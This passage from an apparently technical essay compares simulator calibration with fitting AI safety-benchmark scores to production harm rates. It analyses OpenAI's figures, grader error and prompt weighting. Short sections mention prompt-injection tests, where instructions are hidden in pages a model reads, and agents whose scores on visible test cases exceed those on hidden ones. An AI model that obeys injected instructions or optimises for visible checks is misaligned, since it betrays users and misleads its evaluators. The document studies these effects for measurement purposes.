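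Francom and colleagues say that many practitioners now use modular methods, for philosophical or computational reasons. But fixing part of a model too early can give misleading results. *Bayesian Calibration with Adaptive Model Discrepancy* (2024) reports that Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration can miss some regions of probability entirely and understate the posterior variance. A missed region would matter in the spot-weld example, where the two peaks stood for very different contact resistances. The paper proposes estimating the parameters and the discrepancy's settings jointly, using a functional relationship between them to keep the calculation manageable.

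Han, Santner and Rawlinson (2009) divide the parameters by type instead. Their method chooses tuning parameters by minimising a measure of the discrepancy, and gives physical parameters a prior and a posterior. This avoids treating tuning parameters as if they had true values, while keeping the uncertainty about the physical parameters, which do have them. But it can't separate a physical parameter from everything else that affects the fit. Suppose a falling-ball simulator has gravity as a physical parameter and a drag coefficient as a tuning parameter. Weaker gravity and stronger drag both slow the ball, so the estimate of gravity will still depend heavily on its prior.

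### Testing whether there is a discrepancy

If a simulator had no discrepancy, nothing could be confounded with θ. Statisticians can test for a discrepancy by comparing a model that contains only the simulator and noise with one that also includes a discrepancy. The usual Bayesian measure is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, with each probability averaged over that model's priors.

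The result can depend heavily on what people already know about θ. Suppose a noise-free measurement is 2, θ has a prior mean of 0, and the discrepancy, if there is one, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

| Prior variance of θ | Bayes factor in favour of a discrepancy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 269 |
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 |

With a vague prior, θ can account for the 2 as easily as a discrepancy can, so the test can't detect a discrepancy. The same problem arises with more realistic data. Kamary, Keller and colleagues (2019) cite work by Damblin and others, who used a type of Bayes factor and found that a discrepancy could be confounded with a simulator whose output is linear in its parameters.

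Kamary and colleagues, and later Soleimani and colleagues, replace the Bayes factor with a mixture weight, α, which is near 1 if the simulator alone explains the measurements and near 0 if explaining them also requires a discrepancy. When Soleimani and colleagues simulated 50 datasets with no discrepancy, most of the probability for α was near 1, but there was a second, smaller peak. The model with a discrepancy includes the model without one as a special case, so a discrepancy of almost zero explains these data nearly as well as no discrepancy.

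In simulated data with a discrepancy, the weight was correctly near 0 for correlation lengths of 0.1 or more. At a length of 0.01, where discrepancy and noise look alike, the weight was higher and much more variable. The method assumes that the discrepancy's variance is larger than the noise variance, so it isn't designed to find small discrepancies.

A single weight can also hide where the simulator goes wrong. Soleimani and colleagues simulated falling balls with no discrepancy in the first 20 measurements and a positive one in the other 25. Even with gravity fixed at its true value, the basic method found a discrepancy throughout. With their threshold of 0.3 metres, the probability of a discrepancy jumped from near 0 to near 1 at about the right point. The analyst has to choose the threshold from knowledge of the measurement noise.

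When they estimated gravity as well, the threshold no longer located the discrepancy reliably. They attribute this to genuine confounding between gravity and the discrepancy, and say that Plumlee's orthogonal prior made little difference. The test can then miss air resistance altogether, as it did in the fit to the real basketball.

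## Does the same confounding arise when a safety benchmark is fitted to deployments?

A line fitted from benchmark scores to production rates can hide its faults, just as the basketball fit hid air resistance in the value of gravity. With a discrepancy term, the line is

log(production rate) = α × log(benchmark failure rate) + β + δ(model, category, time) + noise

The benchmark failure rate is the share of benchmark replies that the grader labels unsafe, α is the slope, and β is the intercept. The discrepancy, δ, depends on the model and the category because two models with the same score can behave differently in use, and the size of that difference varies by behaviour. It depends on time because a production rate can change while the model and its score stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that in the median category, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between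 one deployment and the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

Suppose some α, β and δ match the measured rates. Someone who prefers another slope, α′, and another intercept, β′, can use

δ′ = δ + (α − α′) × log(benchmark failure rate) + (β − β′)

and match the same rates exactly. This is the argument for simulators again, with the slope and intercept in place of θ. It works for every model that has already been in use, because its production rate is known and δ′ can make up the difference. For a new model, nobody knows the production rate yet, so the forecaster has to assume a value for the discrepancy, and different slopes then give different forecasts.

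### The fit for hate

OpenAI's researchers fitted α and β separately for each category, by least squares, to three models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They had no discrepancy term, which amounts to treating everything off the line as noise and assuming that the next model will be on the line. Their figures for hate are:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark failure rate | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% |
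| Production rate per 100,000 | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 |

The calculations in this section use these rounded table values. OpenAI used exact counts with a small adjustment (smoothing) that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, so its results differ slightly. In natural logarithms, with scores in per cent and rates per 100,000, the fit goes as follows:

1. The average log score is 1.989, which corresponds to a score of 7.3%. The average log rate is 2.983, or 19.8 per 100,000.
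2. The slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, 0.380, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the log scores, 2.381. This gives α = 0.16.
3. The line passes through the averages, so β = 2.983 − 0.16 × 1.989 = 2.67.
4. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the hate prompts. The log of 5.7 is 1.740, so the forecast is exp(2.67 + 0.16 × 1.740), or about 19 per 100,000.

OpenAI's own forecast was 18.6, and the realised rate was 39.0.

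A slope of 0.16 means that cutting benchmark failures to a tenth would cut the production rate by only about 30%. Many people would expect the two to fall in proportion, which means a slope of 1. They could then choose the intercept that best fits all three models, or simply use the ratio for the latest model, GPT-5.2. The next table gives the discrepancy under each account as a multiplier, exp(δ), on the line's prediction:

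| | Fitted slope, 0.16 | Slope 1, all three models | Slope 1, latest model only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.70 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 1.00 |
| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 19 | 15 | 48 |
| Multiplier GPT-5.4 turned out to need | 2.05 | 2.53 | 0.81 |

With their multipliers, all three accounts reproduce the past rates exactly. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 differ by a factor of three because each assumes a multiplier of 1 for the new model.

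Least squares selects the first column because its multipliers are closest to 1 overall. Even in that column, the benchmark score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the log rates. Sampling error in the production data doesn't explain the rest. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations for each of the three models, so GPT-5's rate is based on about 23 hateful replies and GPT-5.1's on about 76. Random variation in such counts is about 21% and 11%, but the fitted line overestimates GPT-5's rate by a factor of nearly 2 and underestimates GPT-5.1's by a factor of 1.7.

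The multipliers in the middle column also rise from one model to the next. If that rise continued at its average pace, the forecast for GPT-5.4 would be about 142. With the slope fixed at 1, the same three models can support forecasts of 15, 48 or 142, depending on whether the forecaster expects the discrepancy to return to its average, stay where it is or keep growing. Three models are far too few to show which expectation is right.

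The choice of slope happened to matter little for GPT-5.4, because its score of 5.7% is close to the average of 7.3%, where the lines with slopes 0.16 and 1 cross. If it had failed on only 0.5% of the prompts, the line with slope 0.16 would have predicted 13 per 100,000 and the line with slope 1 would have predicted 1.4. The forecast depends most on the slope when a new model scores much better than average, which is what its developer hopes for.

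### Slopes that point the wrong way

For violent wrongdoing, the three models' benchmark failure rates were 1.8%, 4.1% and 2.1%, and their production rates were 35.2, 19.7 and 24.9 per 100,000. The model with the highest benchmark failure rate had the lowest production rate, and the fitted slope is negative, at −0.60. Taken literally, this slope means that making a model safer on the benchmark makes it more dangerous in use. The fitted line predicts a production rate of 24 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, whose benchmark failure rate was 2.9%, but it would have predicted 68 for a failure rate of 0.5%.

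Here are the same calculations for seven of OpenAI's nine categories, with GPT-5.2's production rate for comparison:

| Category | Fitted slope | Fitted line | Slope 1, all three | Slope 1, latest only | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 0.16 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 48.3 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
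| Sexual content | −0.96 | 53.8 | 89.0 | 152.4 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 0.40 | 12.0 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 27.2 | 7.2 | 12.3 |

No rule comes closest in every category. Among the three rules that use the benchmark, the fitted line comes closest in three categories, and each of the others comes closest in two.

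The negative slope for violent wrongdoing gave a better forecast than either version of slope 1. The score and the production rate moved in opposite directions at all three releases, including GPT-5.4's. This would happen by chance in about one category in eight, so one such category isn't surprising. For sexual content, the slope was even more negative, but GPT-5.4's score and production rate both rose, and the actual rate was twice the forecast.

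The two missing categories have scores of zero, which have no logarithm. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no benchmark failures, which OpenAI's smoothing counts as half a failure. With about 300 prompts, that would be a score of 0.17%, and the line, with a slope of 0.80, would predict 0.7 per 100,000. OpenAI's published forecast was also 0.7, but the actual rate was 11.4, about 16 times higher. In the other category, extremism, all four models scored zero, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish them, although their production rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6.

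A forecaster could make the slopes less erratic by assuming that all categories share one, much as the digital-twin researchers assumed that patients had something in common. The shared slope, fitted to the eight categories with usable scores, is about 0.23. It has the expected sign and raises the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing from 0.7 to about 8. But it leaves the forecast for hate at 19, and the assumption is easier to choose after seeing GPT-5.4's rates than before. OpenAI's published forecasts weren't entirely fixed in advance either, since its researchers corrected an error in them after seeing the outcomes, and the correction improved the benchmark's forecasts.

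### A slope has no true value

The slope and intercept of a benchmark mapping are tuning parameters, with no true values to recover, unlike the simple machine's efficiency. Loeppky, Bingham and Welch (2006) point out in *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice* that the mathematics is the same for tuning parameters as for parameters that have a true value.

They also show when the tuned value matters. In their invented example, a chemical's concentration at time x is 1.5 + 3.5 exp(−1.7x), and a simulator with one adjustable parameter, t, predicts 5 exp(−tx). Used alone, the simulator predicts best at t = 0.6, even though the true decay rate is 1.7. When they add an estimated discrepancy to the simulator's prediction, the error is much smaller for most values of t and depends little on which one they choose.

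The spot-weld data showed the same pattern. The best-fitting contact-resistance parameter was 2.5 with a discrepancy term and 7.7 without one. Predictions of weld size were very similar across the plausible values, and Loeppky and colleagues conclude that "agonizing over the choice" is largely irrelevant for this kind of prediction.

A benchmark therefore doesn't need the right slope to describe models already in use. For example, GPT-5.2's rate of hateful replies can be reported from the production figure of 17.8, and any slope can match that figure if the discrepancy accounts for the rest.

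In the chemical example, Loeppky and colleagues had measurements at 11 times and made predictions halfway between them, where the neighbouring measurements largely determine the discrepancy. Forecasting for a new model is different because there are no neighbouring measurements, so errors in the slope directly affect the forecast.

Separating tuning from discrepancy also matters for interpreting a score. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, benchmark failures for hate fell by a factor of 7.6, while the production rate fell by a factor of 2.1. Two explanations fit these numbers. The benchmark may exaggerate improvements, in which case a slope below 1 is right and the developer should discount future gains as well. Or the model may have improved 7.6-fold on requests of this kind while something else changed in deployment, such as the mix of users, in which case the developer should investigate what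 changed.

### Where a benchmark differs from a simulator

A typical simulator gives the same output whenever it runs with the same settings, but a benchmark score is a noisy measurement, because it comes from a limited number of prompts and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the source of the benchmark scores for GPT-5.1 and later models, says these scores are subject to some variation. It also says that scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, so GPT-5.1's score may describe a slightly different version from the one behind its production rate.

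Noise in the scores flattens the fitted slope. If the true log scores have variance V and the noise has variance U, the fitted slope is on average roughly

α × V / (V + U)

If each category has 300 prompts, the three scores for violent wrongdoing correspond to about 5, 12 and 6 failures, and noise could account for roughly three quarters of the variance in the log scores. A true slope of 1 would then be estimated at about 0.26 on average, with enough scatter that a negative estimate would not be surprising. The hate scores vary much more, and by the same calculation noise accounts for only about 6% of their variance. Noise in the scores could therefore plausibly explain the slope of −0.60 for violent wrongdoing, but not the slope of 0.16 for hate.

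Another difference is that the simple machine stays the same when engineers change their simulator, whereas releasing a new model changes both the benchmark score and the real behaviour, and the users may change too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) formalises this by letting the distribution of questions people ask depend on the model. It shows that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still perform worse in use, because people trust it with questions it can't answer.

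For example, suppose an old model gets 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong, and a tenth of its users' questions are hard. Its error rate in use is 2.9%. A new model gets 0.5% of easy questions and 15% of hard ones wrong, so it scores better on any benchmark with a fixed mix of easy and hard questions. But if people trust it enough that 40% of their questions are hard, its error rate in use rises to 6.3%. A mapping fitted to the old model has the wrong discrepancy for the new one, even though the benchmark measured both models correctly.

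The product around the model matters too. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (such as its instructions, memory and tools) and C is the context, including who uses it and who supervises. They compare two medical products built on the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies first. A test of the model alone gives both products the same score, although their answers differ.

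The intercept could absorb the effect of scaffolding only if that effect were the same for every model. Vishwarupe and colleagues put three models in four kinds of scaffolding, collected 180 transcripts, and found that the effect differed between models. One set of instructions, meant to make replies easier for users to check, raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. The discrepancy learned from one model in a product may therefore be wrong for the next model, even if the product stays the same.

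In two respects, the confounding is worse for benchmarks than for simulators. Kennedy and O'Hagan could assume that nearby points on a map had similar discrepancies, and they had hundreds of measurements to test that assumption. There is no obvious way to measure how close GPT-5.4 is to GPT-5.2, and there were only three earlier models. However, developers can run experiments that would be impossible after a chemical plant explosion. For instance, they can run the new model on old conversations before release, which gives a forecast without a fitted mapping.

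### Training against the benchmark

Developers can also change a benchmark score directly, by training on similar prompts. One example is OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. For attacks through connectors, such as a link to the user's email, the failure rate fell from 21.9% for GPT-5.1 to 2.1% for GPT-5.2 and 0.2% for GPT-5.4. A mapping with a slope of 1 would predict about a hundredfold drop in successful attacks. But OpenAI says the test cases come from the same data it used for training, so the scores don't represent how well a model resists new attacks.

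It can also happen by accident, when test questions and answers end up in the text developers collect for training. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) says, citing earlier work, that performance falls quickly when researchers keep the questions out of the training data.

Tuning gives developers an extra reason to train against the benchmark, because the score is now used to predict a production rate. Suppose a developer wants its next model to produce 10 hateful replies per 100,000 in production, down from GPT-5.4's 39. GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% on the benchmark, so the next model would need a proportionally lower score of about 1.5%. Training on prompts similar to the benchmark's achieves that score, and the mapping therefore predicts a rate of 10. But the training has much less effect on ordinary conversations, and the production rate falls only to 30.

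A line through these two models has a slope of 0.20, close to the 0.16 slope for hate across OpenAI's three models. Training against the benchmark could therefore explain a shallow slope, but so could changes in traffic or in the product. Refitting the line wouldn't make it reliable, because the new line would describe models trained about this hard on these prompts, and the developer could train harder next time.

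Choosing prompts that earlier models handled badly, as OpenAI did again for GPT-5.5, can have a similar effect without any training. Two models could be equally unsafe in ordinary use but fail on different prompts. If the benchmark consists of the first model's failures, that model might fail again on half of them and the second on only a tenth. The second model's failure rate would then be five times lower on the benchmark but the same in production.

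*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much optimising against visible cases can inflate a score. AI agents spend hours on engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. They can see some example cases while they work, but their final score comes from hidden ones. Across 21 tasks and 14 models, the finished work scored 18 points higher (out of 100) on the visible cases than on the hidden ones.

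Subtracting 18 points from every visible score, a simple tuned correction, would not work well because the gap varied too much. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon the gap was 35 points, so the corrected score would still be 17 points too high. The gap also depended on the task, averaging about 11 points when the visible and hidden cases were drawn the same way and 24 when they differed by design. On two tasks that required solutions to work on new machines or in new regions, it was 67 to 70 points.

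Cole and colleagues found that the visible scores still ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order as the hidden scores, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so they remained good for comparing models. Optimisation can therefore badly distort the level of a score while mostly preserving the order, but converting a score into a production rate requires the level. The comparison with safety benchmarks is loose, however, because these were engineering scores and the optimisation came from agents improving their solutions, not from developers training a model.

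### Are successive models similar enough?

A defender of the mapping could say that this is too pessimistic. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company and have broadly similar training and users, so predicting one from the other is more like interpolation than extrapolation. In five of the nine categories, the production rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between the two models. GPT-5.4's hate score was also well within the range of earlier scores (2.1% to 15.9%).

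But a score inside the earlier range isn't enough. Interpolation works when conditions that are close together have similar discrepancies, and models with similar scores often don't. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had hate scores of 11.7% and 15.9%, yet their production rates differed by a factor of 3.3. In the category of sexual content involving minors, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 0.9% to one decimal place, but their production rates were 2.4 and 7.2 per 100,000. Those rates are based on only about 5 and 14 replies, so chance may account for some of the difference. For GPT-5.4's hate score, the lines with slopes 0.16 and 1 gave roughly the same prediction, as expected near the middle of the data, but both predictions were too low by more than a factor of two.

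A new model also comes after all the earlier ones, so its forecast extrapolates beyond the data on anything that changes over time, such as the users, the product or the training methods. Williams and colleagues warn that even their forecasts from past conversations, which don't rely on a fitted line, shouldn't be taken as evidence of robustness to step-changes in what models can do.

The similarity of successive models is also a reason to forecast without the benchmark. If little changes between releases, the simplest forecast is that the next model will have the same production rate as the last. Across the seven categories in the table, that forecast was off by a factor of 1.45 (geometric mean), compared with 1.54 for the fitted line and 1.67 and 1.66 for the two versions of slope 1. For these releases, the mapping did no better overall than the forecast made without the benchmark, though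 the differences are small and four models are too few to establish which rule is best in general.

A mapping would be most valuable when a production rate is about to change a lot. Excluding extremism, where every score was zero, the largest change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was in hate, whose rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The benchmark failure rate also rose, from 2.1% to 5.7%, which was a warning of the increase. Rescaling from GPT-5.2 gave a forecast of 48, which was roughly right, while the fitted line gave 19, barely above the previous rate. For sexual content involving minors, the same rescaling gave 27 and the fitted line gave 6.7, when the actual rate was 12.3. A developer who had only the three earlier models could not have known which rule to use for each category.

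## Which parts of the gap can be corrected before fitting?

OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell from three models' scores and production rates whether the right slope for hate was 0.16 or 1. Some causes of the gap can be measured separately, so developers don't have to infer them from the fit. They can count the kinds of request in their traffic, check a grader against human labels, and reword prompts to see whether the score changes.

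### The mix of prompts

If a developer sorts requests into kinds, the production rate is

production rate = Σ (kind's share of traffic) × (failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a model fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 10% of provocative ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 6%. If 99% of real prompts are ordinary and 1% are provocative, the failure rate in production is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 2.08%.

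Without reweighting, the fitted line has to turn 6% into 2.08%. Dividing by 2.9 works for this model, but the next model may need something quite different:

| Next model | Benchmark, equal weights | Production rate | Slope of the line through both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves both failure rates | 3.0% | 1.04% | 1 |
| Halves only the provocative rate | 3.5% | 2.03% | 0.05 |
| Halves only the ordinary rate | 5.5% | 1.09% | 7.4 |

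The prompts and the traffic are the same in every row. The intercept can absorb the difference in mix only if the model improves equally on both kinds of prompt. Otherwise the slope absorbs part of that difference, and the slope's value depends on which kind of prompt the model improved on more. Reweighting gives the right production rate in all three rows.

Equal weights can also make a system look better than its users find it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a chatbot's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing spend 80% of their time on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres.

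Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates. They recommend weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They applied this to 20 models from 2023 and 2024. The refusal rates came from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. These are their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, with the last column converted to a rate per 100,000:

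| Category | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

On the benchmark, the model failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. After weighting, the ratio is about a thousand.

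The calibration preserves the ranking of models within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. It can change the ranking across categories, although Yu and colleagues say that it preserves it. Claude 3 Opus had a higher overall refusal rate than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (84% against 71%), but its four calibrated frequencies add up to about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries, compared with about 1,400 for Llama, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests.

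These estimates are rough. WildChat's users may not be typical, and failing to refuse a request isn't the same as causing harm. The method also doesn't account for severity. Yu and colleagues say they want to show how much prevalence matters, not to estimate risk precisely, and they don't compare their estimates with production rates.

OpenAI's figures allow a crude comparison of that kind. The next table multiplies GPT-5.1's benchmark failure rates by the WildChat shares, although the two sets of categories don't match exactly:

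| Category | Benchmark failure rate | Predicted rate per 100,000 | Measured rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 22 | 38.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 32 | 19.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 391 | 53.0 |

Three of the four predictions are accurate to within a factor of two without any fitting. Prevalence therefore seems to explain much of why self-harm needed a divisor of 1,300 and violent wrongdoing only 210. The prediction for sexual content is seven times too high, perhaps because WildChat users ask for it more often than ChatGPT users do, or because OpenAI defines a failure more narrowly.

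Even the good predictions may be accurate partly because errors cancel out. OpenAI's prompts are unusually provocative, which should make all the predictions too high, but those for self-harm and hate are too low. Other errors must be lowering them, such as a category making up a smaller share of WildChat than of OpenAI's traffic. Weighting by category doesn't correct for prompts that are unusually provocative within their category. Correcting for that would require narrower categories, or a benchmark that draws its prompts at random from real requests.

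A developer can replace WildChat's shares with its own, but estimating the share of rare requests takes a large sample. If 0.05% of requests concern self-harm, a random sample of 200,000 contains about 100 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 10%. Any error in the share carries over in full to the predicted rate. The developer would also need a model to sort the requests, and if the model wrongly put 0.05% of unrelated requests in the self-harm category, the apparent share would roughly double.

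### Grader error

Graders of replies make the same kinds of mistake. A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. If the true unsafe rate is θ, the flagged rate is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 9 of the 10 unsafe replies and about 50 of the 99,990 safe ones. The flagged rate is therefore 59 per 100,000, almost six times the true rate. The correction gives (0.00059 − 0.0005) / (0.9 − 0.0005) = 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000.

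On a benchmark with a true failure rate of 6%, the same grader flags 5.4%. Its mistakes therefore slightly lower the measured failure rate on the benchmark but greatly inflate the rate measured in production.

This can flatten a fitted line. Suppose the next model is truly twice as safe, both on the benchmark and in use. Its flagged benchmark rate falls by half, from 5.4% to 2.7%, but its flagged production rate falls only from 59 to 54.5, because the 50 false positives remain. The line through the two models has a slope of 0.12 instead of 1.

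However, false positives probably don't explain the slope of 0.16 for hate. They are part of every flagged rate, so if all three models had the same false-positive rate, it was at most GPT-5's flagged rate of 11.4 per 100,000. Subtracting 10 per 100,000 from all three flagged rates lowers the slope to 0.08, because GPT-5 had the lowest flagged rate in production despite a high benchmark failure rate.

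### How many human labels a correction needs

In practice, developers have to estimate s and f from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here it is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of replies the grader has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe replies that people have labelled as well.

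For rare behaviour, the middle term is the problem. With 10,000 human-labelled safe replies, a developer would expect about 5 false positives, give or take 2. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 25 per 100,000, compared with a true rate of 10 per 100,000. Reducing the standard error to 2 per 100,000 would take about 1.5 million labels.

There are better ways to use the labels:

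| What people label | Number of labels | Standard error, per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe replies, to estimate the false-positive rate | 10,000 | 25 |
| A random sample of replies, ignoring the grader | 10,000 | 10 |
| Every reply the grader flags among 1 million | About 590 | 1 |

Checking the flagged replies works best because it removes the false positives directly. The developer then divides the confirmed rate, 9 per 100,000, by the sensitivity of 0.9 to get 10 per 100,000. The standard error of 1 assumes that the sensitivity is known, but sensitivity is hard to measure in ordinary traffic because the grader misses only 1 unsafe reply per 100,000 replies, and finding it means searching the unflagged ones. A benchmark has plenty of unsafe replies for measuring sensitivity, but they may be more blatant than those in ordinary traffic and therefore easier to catch.

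Sensitivity can vary a lot between graders. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes grade conversations from eight Norwegian safety scenarios, then compared the grades with GPT-5's, which they used as the reference in place of human labels. The smallest grader rated 44% of the severe failures as minor or acceptable, while the two larger local graders they considered reliable did so for about 10%. GPT-5's repeated grades differed from each other in this way 4% of the time. If the sensitivity in the example were 0.56 instead of 0.9, a confirmed rate of 9 per 100,000 would imply a true rate of 16.

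A correction can also make the estimate worse. If the false-positive rate is only 0.005%, the flagged rate is 14 per 100,000, which is too high by 4. Estimating that false-positive rate from 10,000 labelled safe replies adds a standard error of about 8 per 100,000, so the developer would usually do better to use the flagged rate uncorrected.

Lee and colleagues tested their correction by estimating how often each of six models wins on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Wins are much more common than unsafe replies. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and estimated its error rates from human votes on 10% of the comparisons. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction removed most of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven graders they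 examined on this benchmark, using the human labels directly would have given a lower variance. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini with the correction did better than human labels alone.

### Reusing a correction

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a grader. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In its basic form, the estimate is

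grader's rate on the large sample + (human rate − grader's rate) on the labelled sample

If the grader flags 8% of a large sample as unsafe, and on the labelled sample it flags 7.5% while people find 6% unsafe, the corrected estimate is 8 + (6 − 7.5) = 6.5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's labels less weight when the grader is poor.

Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased if the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the large one. That would happen if a developer learned the correction on a benchmark and applied it to production. In the running example, people find 6% of benchmark replies unsafe and the grader flags 5.45%, a difference of 0.55 percentage points, or 550 per 100,000. Adding that to the flagged production rate of 59 per 100,000 gives about 610, but the true rate is 10. The correction based on s and f still gives 10 if the grader judges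 both sets of replies equally well.

A grader may judge some models' replies more accurately than others'. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f, known as Youden's J, for graders marking two models' answers to exam questions. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Since the correction divides by J, a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in p − f by about 11.

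Applying one correction to all models can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A gives unsafe replies 4% of the time and model B 5%, and the grader catches 90% of A's but only 60% of B's, with no false positives. It flags 3.6% of A's replies and 3.0% of B's. Dividing both by A's catch rate of 0.9 gives 4.0% and 3.3%, so B looks safer although it is worse. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real exam data, where the whole confidence interval had the wrong sign. In a score-to-rate mapping, such an error would look like a discrepancy specific to one model. Avoiding it requires some human labels for each new model, and production labels don't exist until a model is released.

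All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that a corrected grader inherits the limitations of those labels and may not protect groups who are absent from the labelled data. People and graders can also disagree often on matters of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which chatbot's answer was better in only 68% of comparisons.

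### Sensitivity to wording

A benchmark usually asks each question in one way, although users would ask it in many. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write a model's score on question i as

score = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + noise

where θᵢ is the model's average performance over natural ways of asking the question and s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording (not the grader's sensitivity). With only one wording, θᵢ and s(xᵢ) are confounded, just as a simulator's parameters and its discrepancy are. Jo and Wilson can separate the two only by assuming that the wording effects average to zero over natural wordings, and then sampling several of them.

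They tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight tasks. One task is to pick which of two words has more letters, and another is to pick which of two statements is sarcastic. For each question, they took 20 rewordings from an existing collection and shuffled any answer options. Accuracy with the original wording was up to 15 percentage points above or below the average over rewordings. On single questions, accuracy with a typical rewording was 10 to 50 points away from that question's average.

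The direction of the difference varied between models. On a rhyming task, the original wording made one Llama model look worse and one Qwen model look better. On a task about cause and effect, two smaller models beat larger ones from their own families, but the order reversed after averaging over rewordings.

These tests used small models and measured capability, not safety. Jo and Wilson also briefly checked the larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The differences were about 0 to 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. These results don't show how much rewording changes the rate of unsafe replies.

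If safety benchmarks have similar wording effects, the intercept can absorb them only when they shift every model's log score equally. Suppose two models both fail on 6% of prompts, averaged over wordings, and both have a production rate of 20 per 100,000. The benchmark's wording suits one model better than the other, so they score 4% and 8%. A line through these two points has a slope of zero, which suggests that the benchmark score is unrelated to the production rate.

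The harder problem in averaging over rewordings is finding wordings that resemble what users type. Jo and Wilson's mathematical argument guarantees an improvement only if the new wordings are closer to natural ones than the original was. Averaging also takes more model runs, but computing time is rarely the main problem. If rewording changes the failure rate on a typical question by 30 points, using 20 wordings reduces the error to about 7 points per question and 0.4 points when averaged over 300 questions.

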